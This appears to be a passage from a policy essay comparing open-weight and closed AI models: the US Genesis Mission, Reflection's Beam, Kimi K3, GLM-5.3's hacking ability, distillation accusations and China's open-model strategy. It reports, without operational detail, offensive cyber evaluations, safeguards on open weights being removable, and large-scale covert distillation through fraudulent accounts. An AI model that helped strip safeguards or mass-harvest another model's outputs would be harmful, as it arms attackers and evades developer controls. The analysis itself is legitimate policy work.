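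The Ohio company might switch to Alibaba's Qwen, since DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer that the DHS order names. But that could create a different problem if the company hopes to sell to the military. In a July 2026 memo, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (Department of Defense, 2026), the Pentagon told contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company, with a temporary exception for one law while a court considered a challenge. The listing restricts Pentagon purchases but doesn't make it illegal for an American business to download Qwen.

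Purchasing rules can still influence companies that the government cannot command. A firm with one federal customer and a hundred private ones may not want to maintain two versions of a product, so it may choose a base model that every customer can accept. Many large American open models are adapted from Chinese ones, so the firm would need a strong model that was itself acceptable, as was every model it was built from, and American developers had published few of these.

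## The Genesis Mission: a government programme that publishes weights

The US government has started to help fill that gap. Through the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department plans to publish the weights of a large American model that anyone can adapt. Genesis is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI programme, but it is a science programme, not an AGI project. Whether it is an example of coexistence depends on what the government publishes and what it keeps private.

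### What the November 2025 order set up

President Trump launched the mission on November 24, 2025, with an order published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but he set a much narrower task than building AGI. The Energy Department must combine its laboratories' supercomputers, cloud computing and the government's scientific data into one platform. Researchers will use it to train models for particular sciences and to build agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as testing a hypothesis. The first subjects include fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The order doesn't mention AGI or open weights. The goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

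The Department of Energy relies heavily on private companies. In December 2025 it announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, chip makers and cloud companies (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). Some already had projects with the laboratories and others had only expressed interest, so being on the list may not mean much.

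By July 2026 the laboratories had formed a consortium with 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations. The Department of Energy (2026) said that members had committed more than $800 million. The total includes direct funding, computing credits, access to models and staff expertise, but the announcement gives no breakdown. Cloud companies can value credits at list price, which is higher than their own cost of supplying the computing, so the contributions may cost members much less than $800 million.

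Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission but have spread it widely. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy set aside $293 million of its own for research teams. The mission had 297 projects by October, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). By comparison, the American start-up Reflection AI signed a single deal for $6.3 billion of computing power in June. Some scientists also suspect that Genesis is taking money from other research. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, disputed reports of this in his interview with Zhang.

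### How laboratory staff reach models

Genesis researchers get their models through a shared "Model Access Gateway", which the department demonstrated in a recorded video in July 2026. A user signs in through their institution, picks a model and generates a key that lets their software call it, without waiting for purchase approval. The gateway offers frontier models, which are mostly closed.

A closed model can also run on a laboratory's own hardware. OpenAI agreed to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at a national laboratory. The weights then leave the company's data centres without becoming public.

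The laboratories use open models as well. Meta reported in July that its Segment Anything and DINO models, which analyse images, were part of the first Genesis projects at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Until that summer, the department had mostly used other people's open models.

### Genesis-Science-1

On August 7, 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weight models for science. Arcee AI, a small American company that publishes the weights of all its models, is developing the first one, Genesis-Science-1. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes the model as "trillion-parameter-class", meaning its weights contain roughly a trillion numbers. Arcee is building it on the next generation of its Trinity models.

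Arcee finds the computing power and does the training. Scientists at the national laboratories choose the problems, supply data and judge the results. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who inherits old Fortran code, a half-finished simulation and conflicting logs. Arcee will train the model on reconstructions of such jobs, errors included. The model will have to recover when a run fails and leave a record that another scientist can check.

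The department wants outsiders to contribute at every stage. Companies can offer open-weight base models for others to fine-tune, as long as they disclose where the models came from. Universities and other research organisations can supply scientific data. Teams that know how to fine-tune can adapt Genesis-Science-1 to a particular field, for example to serve as a lab assistant or a fast substitute for a slow simulation.

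Applicants first send only a description of their material. Reviewers then check, among other things, its scientific value and who holds the rights to it. Contributors keep ownership and set the terms of use, and the Department of Energy (2026) promises them credit in the technical report and early access for evaluation. The first applications for training data were due on August 14 and the selected data two weeks later, leaving little time for a five-stage review.

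Fine-tuners would have much more freedom here than under the licensed scheme Forethought suggests for a single AGI project. A graduate student whose application fails can still download the finished model and adapt it without asking anyone.

How much freedom companies get depends on the licence, which neither Arcee nor the department names in its announcements. Arcee released its earlier model Trinity-Large-Thinking under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell a model, according to The Decoder. Arcee will probably choose that licence again, though the terms that contributors attach to their data could complicate the choice. Some other American licences are stricter. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, but a business with revenue above $20 million must negotiate its own deal with Meta before it can sell a hosted version, according to *Reflection's Beam aims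 to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026).

In July Arcee promised to release Genesis-Science-1 "later this year", but by early December there was no public sign of it. The Department of Energy still listed Open Models among its Genesis programmes in late October. The schedule was ambitious for a company of Arcee's size. Training the base model for Trinity-Large-Thinking, which has about 400 billion parameters, took 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia chips and cost about $20 million, roughly half of all the venture capital Arcee had raised. Arcee says it has secured the computing power for Genesis-Science-1, which is about two and a half times as large.

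### Reflection AI and Beam

Reflection AI, founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, has a bigger role than Arcee, at least on paper. In May 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding to become the "foundational intelligence layer" for all 17 national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*. The laboratories can adapt Reflection's models to their own data and run them on the department's computers. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, says the models should support work on 26 research challenges.

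When Reflection signed, it had not published a frontier model. It released the weights of Beam, its first open model, on October 16 under Apache 2.0. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Z.ai had already replaced in August. Marshall notes that neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matches the best Chinese models on a common test of agent tasks. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ranks Beam 11th of 12 open-weight models on an independent index, though FutureSearch's figures for Beam's score are inconsistent.

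Reflection fell behind despite having enough chips. It used 10,500 of them for four weeks on reinforcement learning alone, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. That is more than four times the chip time Arcee needed to train Trinity's base model. A laboratory that wanted only the most capable open model would still pick a Chinese one, so Beam's main attraction is that an American company made it.

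It is also unclear how much the laboratories use Reflection's models. FutureSearch describes all of the company's government deals as memoranda without a price, which could lead to large contracts or to nothing.

### Why a state wants weights it can hold

The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives practical reasons for using open weights. A laboratory may need to run a model on its own systems, keep the same version for years, adapt it to a specialised field and avoid depending permanently on a company's hosted service. Keeping the same version is particularly important in science because nobody can repeat an experiment that used a hosted model once the supplier changes or retires it.

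Holding the weights also makes adaptation easier. A fusion laboratory could fine-tune a model on unpublished results without sending them to a company, and it would own the improved copy. The laboratories already use closed models for research, so Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, exaggerates when he says, "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model." He compares it to studying a rocket without being allowed to take the engine apart. He is right that scientists can examine the inside of an open model and test it however they like, but that doesn't guarantee they would find a back door.

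A model used on a classified network has to run inside it, because the network is separate from the public internet. Staff can bring in a copy of published weights without involving the developer, but a closed company can also install its model there, as several have agreed to do for the Pentagon. Classified networks are therefore a less clear reason to use published weights than they seem. The more important difference is who sets the rules once the model is installed.

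The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about this issue. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web reported that the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in March. Palantir, a defence contractor, removed Claude from the systems it provides to the Pentagon, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September the appeals court in Washington upheld another. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case.

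In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that open weights give a government more control than a contract does. A government that holds the weights doesn't depend on the supplier's policies, financial health or staff security clearances. If the Pentagon had been using a model licensed under Apache 2.0, the developer could have objected to autonomous weapons but could not have enforced the objection.

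Grogan's argument is convincing for a model the government already has, but less so for the next one. A developer that disliked how the military used its work could stop publishing new models, and the Pentagon's copy would soon be out of date.

The Pentagon also found a simpler solution on May 1, 2026, when it announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI, wording that doesn't include the limits Anthropic wanted. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that the Pentagon also meant to avoid dependence on any one supplier. Competition among mostly closed companies therefore gave it much of the freedom that Grogan expects from open weights. This worked because other companies accepted the terms. If they had all insisted on Anthropic's limits, open weights would have been the easiest way to avoid those limits.

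This should worry people who support open models as a way to spread power. Published weights let armies as well as citizens use AI without a company's permission. Anthropic's refusal was a weak check on the state, but no developer can refuse in that way once its weights are public.

### Military use on the public record

One of the eight companies, Reflection, specialises in open models, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, also publishes some. BeInCrypto's *US Department of War Signs AI Agreements With 7 Top Tech Companies* says Nvidia's share of the work includes its open Nemotron models. The claim is plausible, though BeInCrypto is a cryptocurrency news site and not an ideal source on defence contracts. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names the networks as Impact Level 6, which handles secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official term for more sensitive systems.

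These agreements show that the Pentagon plans to use open-weight models on classified networks, but not that it has used one in an operation. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that only some of the companies were already on contract in May. Officials did not say which models would run first, and Reflection would not release Beam for another five months. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) about how little the Pentagon was telling Congress and the public about its use of these tools.

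Intelligence agencies may well run open models in secret, since anyone can download the weights without signing a contract or leaving much of a record. The public evidence doesn't establish that they do. The alleged use of Meta's models by people connected with the Chinese military became public partly because researchers published papers about it, and most military users have no reason to publish.

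### What Genesis keeps closed

The planned release of Genesis-Science-1 includes the weights, a technical report and public demonstrations. The announcements include no promise to publish the training data or the software that will run the model's tools and record its work. Material from the laboratories can enter the project only after the department's release review, which should keep classified data out. The platform is closed to the public because the order requires strict vetting of anyone who uses it.

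A laboratory could also take the published model, train it further on restricted data and keep the result private. The public would then have the base model, while the government had a better version for its own work. The Atomic Energy Commission made a similar distinction when it supplied isotopes to hospitals but kept the bomb material for itself.

The release review checks only what goes into the model. As the government argued in the *Progressive* case, someone can combine harmless pieces of information into something dangerous, and a model trained on a great deal of biology might do this for its users. LawAI, a legal research group, sees the Genesis order as an opportunity to modernise oversight of research that could have harmful uses. The laboratories' scientists will evaluate Genesis-Science-1, but their published plans mostly concern whether its scientific work is sound. If the reported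 exemption of open models from federal testing applies, nobody outside the project would have to check the finished model for dangerous abilities.

### Would a government publish the frontier?

Genesis meets part of the test of coexistence. The government encourages people to adapt open models and has asked them to help build one. New American base models are appearing, though the department's own is unfinished. But the test also requires the government project to keep the lead it is meant to have, and Genesis has no such lead. Its researchers get frontier models from private companies, and rival states can already download open models that are probably about as capable as Genesis-Science-1 will be. The new model's main advantage would be what it learned from the laboratories' material, and the department chooses how much of that material to release.

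An AGI project that held the frontier would face a much harder decision, because publishing its best model would give every rival abilities that only the project had. Even Reflection, whose business is open weights, restricted Laser, an AI tool that breaks into computer systems to test their security, to approved commercial partners when it offered the tool in November. A security agency with a more powerful model would be at least as cautious.

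A government could still keep its most capable models secret in one project while the Energy Department went on publishing older or more specialised ones. That would suit many fine-tuners, provided the published models were good enough to compete with Chinese ones.

But the companies that make the published models would be vulnerable. Reflection rents many of its chips from SpaceX for roughly $150 million a month, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. SpaceX also develops its own AI and supplies the Pentagon. If a government project needed those chips, Reflection could lose them within three months, even if no law banned open weights. The department could offer time on its own supercomputers, but its scientists need those too.

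The order that created Genesis does not require the Department of Energy to publish any weights, so a future energy secretary could cancel the open models initiative and keep the rest of the mission.

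## Kimi K3 and the lead of closed models over open ones

The strongest open model of July 2026 came from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with far less money than OpenAI or Anthropic. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and at first only sold access to it. On July 27 it published the full weights on Hugging Face, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). K3 was only months behind the best American closed models. If open developers could follow a government AGI project as closely, they would undermine any of the project's goals that required a longer lead.

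### What K3 could do

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot didn't have enough chips to meet demand and stopped accepting new subscribers within days. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines. A developer with few chips can reach more users that way and still earn money from its own service.

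Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description published with the weights, lists nine coding tests. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on all nine, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on seven and Anthropic's Fable 5 on three. One of the wins over Fable is doubtful, because Fable fell back to a downgraded mode on 35% of that test's tasks. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that K3 ranked second on one outside general index and third on another.

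Users were less impressed when they gave K3 harder work, according to reactions collected in *On Kimi K3* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. One user asked several models to solve a difficult machine-learning design problem. Fable gave a simple solution that would work, a version of GPT-5.6 gave a complicated one that would also work, and K3 gave a complicated one that would not work.

K3 did worst at hacking. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed it jointly with the British AI Security Institute (AISI). They asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack, which would take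 a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. No one was defending the network.

### How many months behind?

Testers usually estimate the lag by finding an older closed model that scores about as well as the new open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used this method shortly before K3's weights came out. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on the simulated network attack. AISI had found gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

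Other estimates cover general ability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the result of the American centre's April test. Lambert and Zvi both judged K3 in July, before many people had used it, and Hugging Face gave its estimate in the autumn.

| Source | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, via Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | about 8 |
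| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Zvi | Kimi K3 | general | at least 4, probably 6 |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3 | general | 3 to 5 |
| Hugging Face, autumn report | best open models | general | 2 to 5 |

The lag was probably shrinking, but not as fast as the table suggests, because the rows cover different models and tests. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) relied on rankings in which K3 led on one kind of coding but came behind Fable overall, and no row in the table supports its headline. The lag also seems to be larger on longer tasks, which matters for an AGI project because its models would presumably do long, independent work such as research.

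A lag measured in months can also shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. If closed models start improving twice as fast, they improve as much in six months as they used to in a year. Zvi makes this point when he writes that "the months are denser now".

All these estimates measure the lead from the date a company releases or announces a closed model, but a government project would gain an ability on the day its own staff could use it. Outsiders would not know how long its real lead was, as with the unreleased models that found the weaknesses in cryptography.

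### A Zhipu model catches up with Mythos Preview

Open models caught up sooner than expected in hacking, the ability that worried governments most. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found the model around seven months ahead of the trend. At the earlier pace, the best models would have reached its level in November.

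In September, an American frontier developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describe this in a joint report of November 20 and conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity.

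The developer had a commercial reason to make an open competitor look dangerous. But the committees add that NIST identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open model at hacking so far. The comparison with Mythos Preview covers only building exploits, and AISI's tests suggest that open models lag further behind in long attacks.

The model was almost certainly GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) explains that Z.ai trained it to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. It has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3, so specialised training evidently mattered more than size.

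*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to the model, then published the weights two weeks later. Hospitals had far longer than that to install Microsoft's update before WannaCry. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

Attackers may not need the best open model. The House committees cite public reports of break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

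### Distillation and the case against Moonshot

Distillation includes training a new model on a stronger model's answers and using the stronger model to grade the new model's attempts, so that the developer trains only on the good ones. In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that distillation has become more valuable because much of a model's ability now comes from practice with feedback. A lab can use a competitor's model as the teacher instead of building all the exercises itself.

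Labs also distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, called this kind of distillation vital, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He objected to large-scale, covert copying of American models.

On July 22, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, Chiacu reported for Reuters. He also said the company had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training. Other officials raised the possibility of sanctions.

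According to Stout, Anthropic had already accused three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to pass for an ordinary customer's.

The evidence that outsiders could check was weaker. Zvi quotes a user who found that K3 claimed to be Claude about one time in ten, and others who noticed that it reasons in a style similar to Claude's. This is suspicious, but a model could also pick up these habits from the many Claude answers that people have posted online.

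K3's poor hacking results may be another sign of distillation, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. Fable refuses many hacking tasks, so a model trained on its answers would learn little about hacking. But a lab that left hacking out of its training might get the same result.

The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Anthropic released Fable in June and switched it off from June 12 to July 1, so Moonshot had less than four weeks of access before announcing K3. That might be enough to improve the last stage of training but not to build the base model. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for much longer.

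Interconnects concludes that distillation contributed relatively little to K3. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, also thinks distillation can't explain K3's performance, even though his employer would benefit if people believed it could. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied GPT models. Beijing called the American accusations baseless, according to DW. Moonshot probably distilled Claude to some extent, but most of K3's ability seems to come from Moonshot's own work.

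### What a project gains by serving nobody

Restricting a government model to cleared staff would protect it from distillation and so lengthen the project's lead, though perhaps not by much. Zvi cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's base training is about eight months behind the frontier, and Zvi himself puts the whole model six months behind. If distillation accounted for the entire difference, stopping it would add two months to K3's lag. That is a rough guess, because Moonshot's own later training must account for some of it.

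Secrecy would do least to protect a closed model's lead in abilities that open models can learn without a stronger model's help. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so Z.ai could improve GLM-5.3's hacking through repeated attempts. Strategic advice is harder to check, so a stronger model's judgement is more useful there.

With this protection, hospitals, companies and scientists outside the project couldn't use the model, and the project would earn nothing from it. The project could instead sell access and try to block suspicious accounts, but any answer good enough to help a customer is also good enough to train on. Thompson thinks stopping distillation entirely is nearly impossible, because distillers send questions just as customers do.

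American fine-tuners would also be worse off if a government project absorbed the leading labs and stopped offering their models to the public. US labs' terms of service forbid competitors to distil their models, so some American developers of open models distil Chinese ones instead, and those were partly distilled from American closed models. Thompson gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American start-up that used Chinese models to start its own training. Chinese developers would lose access to the best models they distil, which would eventually hurt the Americans who rely on Chinese models.

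Thompson would do the opposite and ban terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. That would help American open developers catch up with Chinese ones, but a project trying to protect a secret lead could not accept that rule for its own model.

### Do open weights deter investment?

Ball set off an argument about investment with a post on K3. He wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage companies from spending on better frontier models. He also predicted that a world dominated by open weights would end in "AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

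In Interconnects, Lambert agrees with the first claim. He says strong free models force closed labs to lower their prices, which leaves them less profit to spend on the next model. Investors also expect the labs to be worth less in the long run, so the labs find it harder to raise money. Lambert welcomes this because slower progress gives people more time to deal with new dangers and leaves less power with a few companies. He still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the world's most valuable companies.

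Stout rejects both of Ball's claims, citing Linux. Linux is free and does much of what Windows does, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud-computing business on it. It also shows that private developers can supply a free public good without the state. Stout also argues that Ball's position is inconsistent, because customers will pay for frontier models if they are far better, and if customers won't pay, the models weren't worth the premium.

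That last argument leaves out how long the lead lasts. Suppose a new model costs $4 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until an open model matches it, after which competition removes the profit. The lab makes $2 billion if its lead lasts six months but loses $1 billion if it lasts three, even though customers valued the model just as highly while it was ahead. A shorter lead can therefore deter investment in a model that people are eager to buy.

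Thompson argues that a lab can keep making money after others catch up, because somebody still has to pay for the chips that run an open model. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that models process), compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Users report that K3 needs many more tokens for the same job, and if it needs twice as many, the saving on output disappears.

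Thompson illustrates the long-run effect in Stratechery with three suppliers of an identical product, whose costs are $10, $15 and $20 a unit. If buyers need all three, the price settles near $20, so the lowest-cost supplier earns about $10 a unit and the highest-cost supplier earns almost nothing. Thompson thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably have the lowest costs for frontier-quality work, because they have months to make each model more efficient before anyone matches it.

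Prices don't clearly support him. When AISI ran the simulated network attack, each attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. At the developers' advertised prices, it would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. But neither side's prices show what its models cost to run, because American labs can charge well above cost while chips are scarce, and the House committees say leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with state support.

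Ball and Lambert are probably right that open weights reduce investment at the frontier, but nobody in this debate has measured the effect. The size of that effect depends partly on how much business the closed labs lose. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). The other 5% could still bring in a lot of money if it included the hardest and most valuable work.

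### American companies that already use Chinese models

The November House report describes some of that business. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one version helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

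DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid any Chinese developer, so spending on those developers is a poor measure of how widely American firms use their models.

The committees compare the situation to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Software is easier to replace than equipment on a cell tower, and the committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. They add that renamed and adapted copies are hard to trace and would also be hard to remove. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive".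 In the parts of the committees' report that it reviewed, the committees do not accuse any of the three of breaking the law.

The three companies show why firms choose Chinese models, but because they were hand-picked, they can't show how far the American economy depends on those models. The committees found that no American open model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance, and they recommend building one that does. A secret AGI project would not help meet this demand. If it also took over the closed labs, companies like Airbnb would have even more reason to use Qwen.

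### A project paid for by taxes

Ball's argument doesn't directly apply to a project that Congress pays for, because such a project doesn't need customers whom K3 could take. But many proposals for a central project include private money. Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture with cloud companies, and Bostrom would sell shares to investors worldwide. Those investors would care about a shrinking lead for the same reasons OpenAI's investors do now.

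A purely public project would need legislators to keep funding it. If an open model matched each new ability within five months, some would ask why taxpayers should spend billions on such a short advantage. Others would see the same model as proof that China was catching up and vote for more money. The reaction to K3 suggests that support for more spending would be at least as strong as the doubts. Within a week of the announcement, White House officials were accusing China of theft, and nobody in the administration seems to have concluded that competing wasn't worthwhile.

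Open weights can still reduce what a public project achieves. A project meant to keep a hacking tool from other governments would have to develop a new tool every few months, and taxpayers would pay the whole cost because the project couldn't sell anything.

Public money could also pay for open models. Ball recalls that supporters of open weights lobbied him, while he was in government, for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups would have trained models there at subsidised rates and released them for free. He regards this as the logical end of an open-weight world and dislikes it. But the Genesis Mission already supports an open model on a much smaller scale, and private companies still build most other open models.

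### From secret project to open weights

An invented example shows what closed products contribute. Suppose a secret project has a model that can find serious software flaws in month 0. A company sells a closed model with the same ability in month 4, and open models catch up in month 9. Defenders need six months with such a model to find and fix the flaws in their software. Without the closed product, open developers would have nothing to distil and would not catch up until month 11.

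| Month | With a closed product | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The project gains the ability | The project gains the ability |
| 4 | Defenders start using the closed product | Defenders have nothing to use |
| 9 | Open models gain the ability | The project is still alone |
| 10 | Defenders finish their repairs | The project is still alone |
| 11 | – | Open models gain the ability, and defenders start using them |
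| 17 | – | Defenders finish their repairs |

Without the closed product, the project's lead grows from nine months to eleven. But the public is worse off, because attackers and defenders then get the ability on the same day, and the time in which attackers have it and defenders aren't ready grows from one month to six.

The project could avoid this by looking for flaws itself from month 0 and warning the software makers. If the repairs took six months, they would be finished before open models caught up in either case. But the project would have to give up the flaws as tools for spying, which the NSA was unwilling to do for years with EternalBlue. It also couldn't easily search the private code of every bank and hospital, whereas banks and hospitals could use a closed product to search their own.

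One compromise would be for the project to give approved defenders early access without selling to the public. The June 2026 executive order provides for something like this with its trusted partners. The project could fairly easily monitor a few dozen large companies for distillation, but small hospitals need the help more. Every organisation it admitted would add another account that someone could steal or misuse.

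## China's state support for open models and its talk of limits

China's government allowed Chinese companies to publish the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing could certainly stop such releases, by law or by other means, and so must have judged the risk acceptable.

China has no publicly known central AGI project. Its policy documents often mention "general AI", meaning broadly capable systems that raise productivity rather than machines that match people at everything. China is therefore an example of a state that steers AI closely while many companies build it. Its example offers little evidence of what Beijing would do with the weights of a secret national project.

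### Plans, subsidies and state shareholders

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, traces Chinese support for open technology to the early 2000s, when the government funded Red Flag Linux to replace Microsoft Windows. The national AI plan of 2017 encouraged open-source platforms. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the "AI+" initiative, which supports open-source development as a way to spread AI through the whole economy. Businesses can adapt open models without paying licence fees, and using them makes the country less reliant on foreign software.

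The government also subsidizes AI, but most of this support isn't tied to publishing weights. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and other subsidies reduce what customers pay to use models. Cheap electricity is as useful to ByteDance, which keeps its Doubao models closed, as it is to companies that release their weights. Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have funded open-source AI specifically, but Luong puts their spending only in the millions.

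Public bodies also own parts of the leading start-ups. WireScreen (2026), a firm that traces company ownership, linked 18 government bodies to 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company. The national pension fund had the largest share, 7.4%. All 18 invested through funds and partnerships, so none appears on the direct share register. DeepSeek is also partly state-owned, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. These holdings don't show that officials decide what the companies publish. A pension fund may be investing only for the return, and Beijing can give a company orders without owning any of it.

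The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China nevertheless concluded in November that open release is a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. They cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes a law professor who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too. These statements show how some Chinese scholars see open release, but they aren't evidence that anyone ordered Moonshot to publish K3.

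The government benefits from the releases, whoever decided on them. In July 2026, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body based in Shanghai. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead AI governance would win little support without models that people around the world already use.

### The two feedback loops

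Luong argues that open models strengthen China through two feedback loops, the first of which is digital. A lab publishes a model, other developers adapt it and share the results, and the next models build on what those developers learned. By the end of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, more than any Western model family. The site's most downloaded model late that year was a video-captioning tool that ByteDance, an Alibaba competitor, had fine-tuned from Qwen. Starting from Qwen meant ByteDance didn't have to repeat the expensive first stage of training.

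The number of open models has also grown quickly. Using Epoch AI's data, Luong counted 32 Chinese open models in 2022 and 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622. The Chinese government claimed 1,509 in July 2025. Luong warns that such totals depend heavily on whether they include derivatives.

The second loop runs through factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer fine-tunes a small model to inspect its products, and the cameras on the production line generate data that isn't on the internet. Developers use the data to improve the model, which the manufacturer can then use for harder jobs. At one factory in Guangdong, AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Small models like this don't need the most advanced chips, so American export controls hardly affect them.

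Luong gives much better evidence for the first loop than for the second. The Guangdong factory saved money, but the example doesn't show that its data improved anyone else's model. A company that fine-tunes downloaded weights can keep both its data and the improved copy to itself, and many have good commercial reasons to do so. A co-founder of Z.ai complained in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". Luong also notes that American services still received 93% of visits to the websites of leading language models in August 2025.

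If the second loop does work, a secret American project would be at a disadvantage. It could have the most capable model in the world and still learn nothing from factories, because no factory would be using the model.

### Chip shortages and reluctant customers

Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or was forced into it. The argument that it was forced starts with a shortage of chips. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while one estimate put China's main cloud providers below $40 billion. A company with too few chips to serve all its customers loses less by giving away its model weights.

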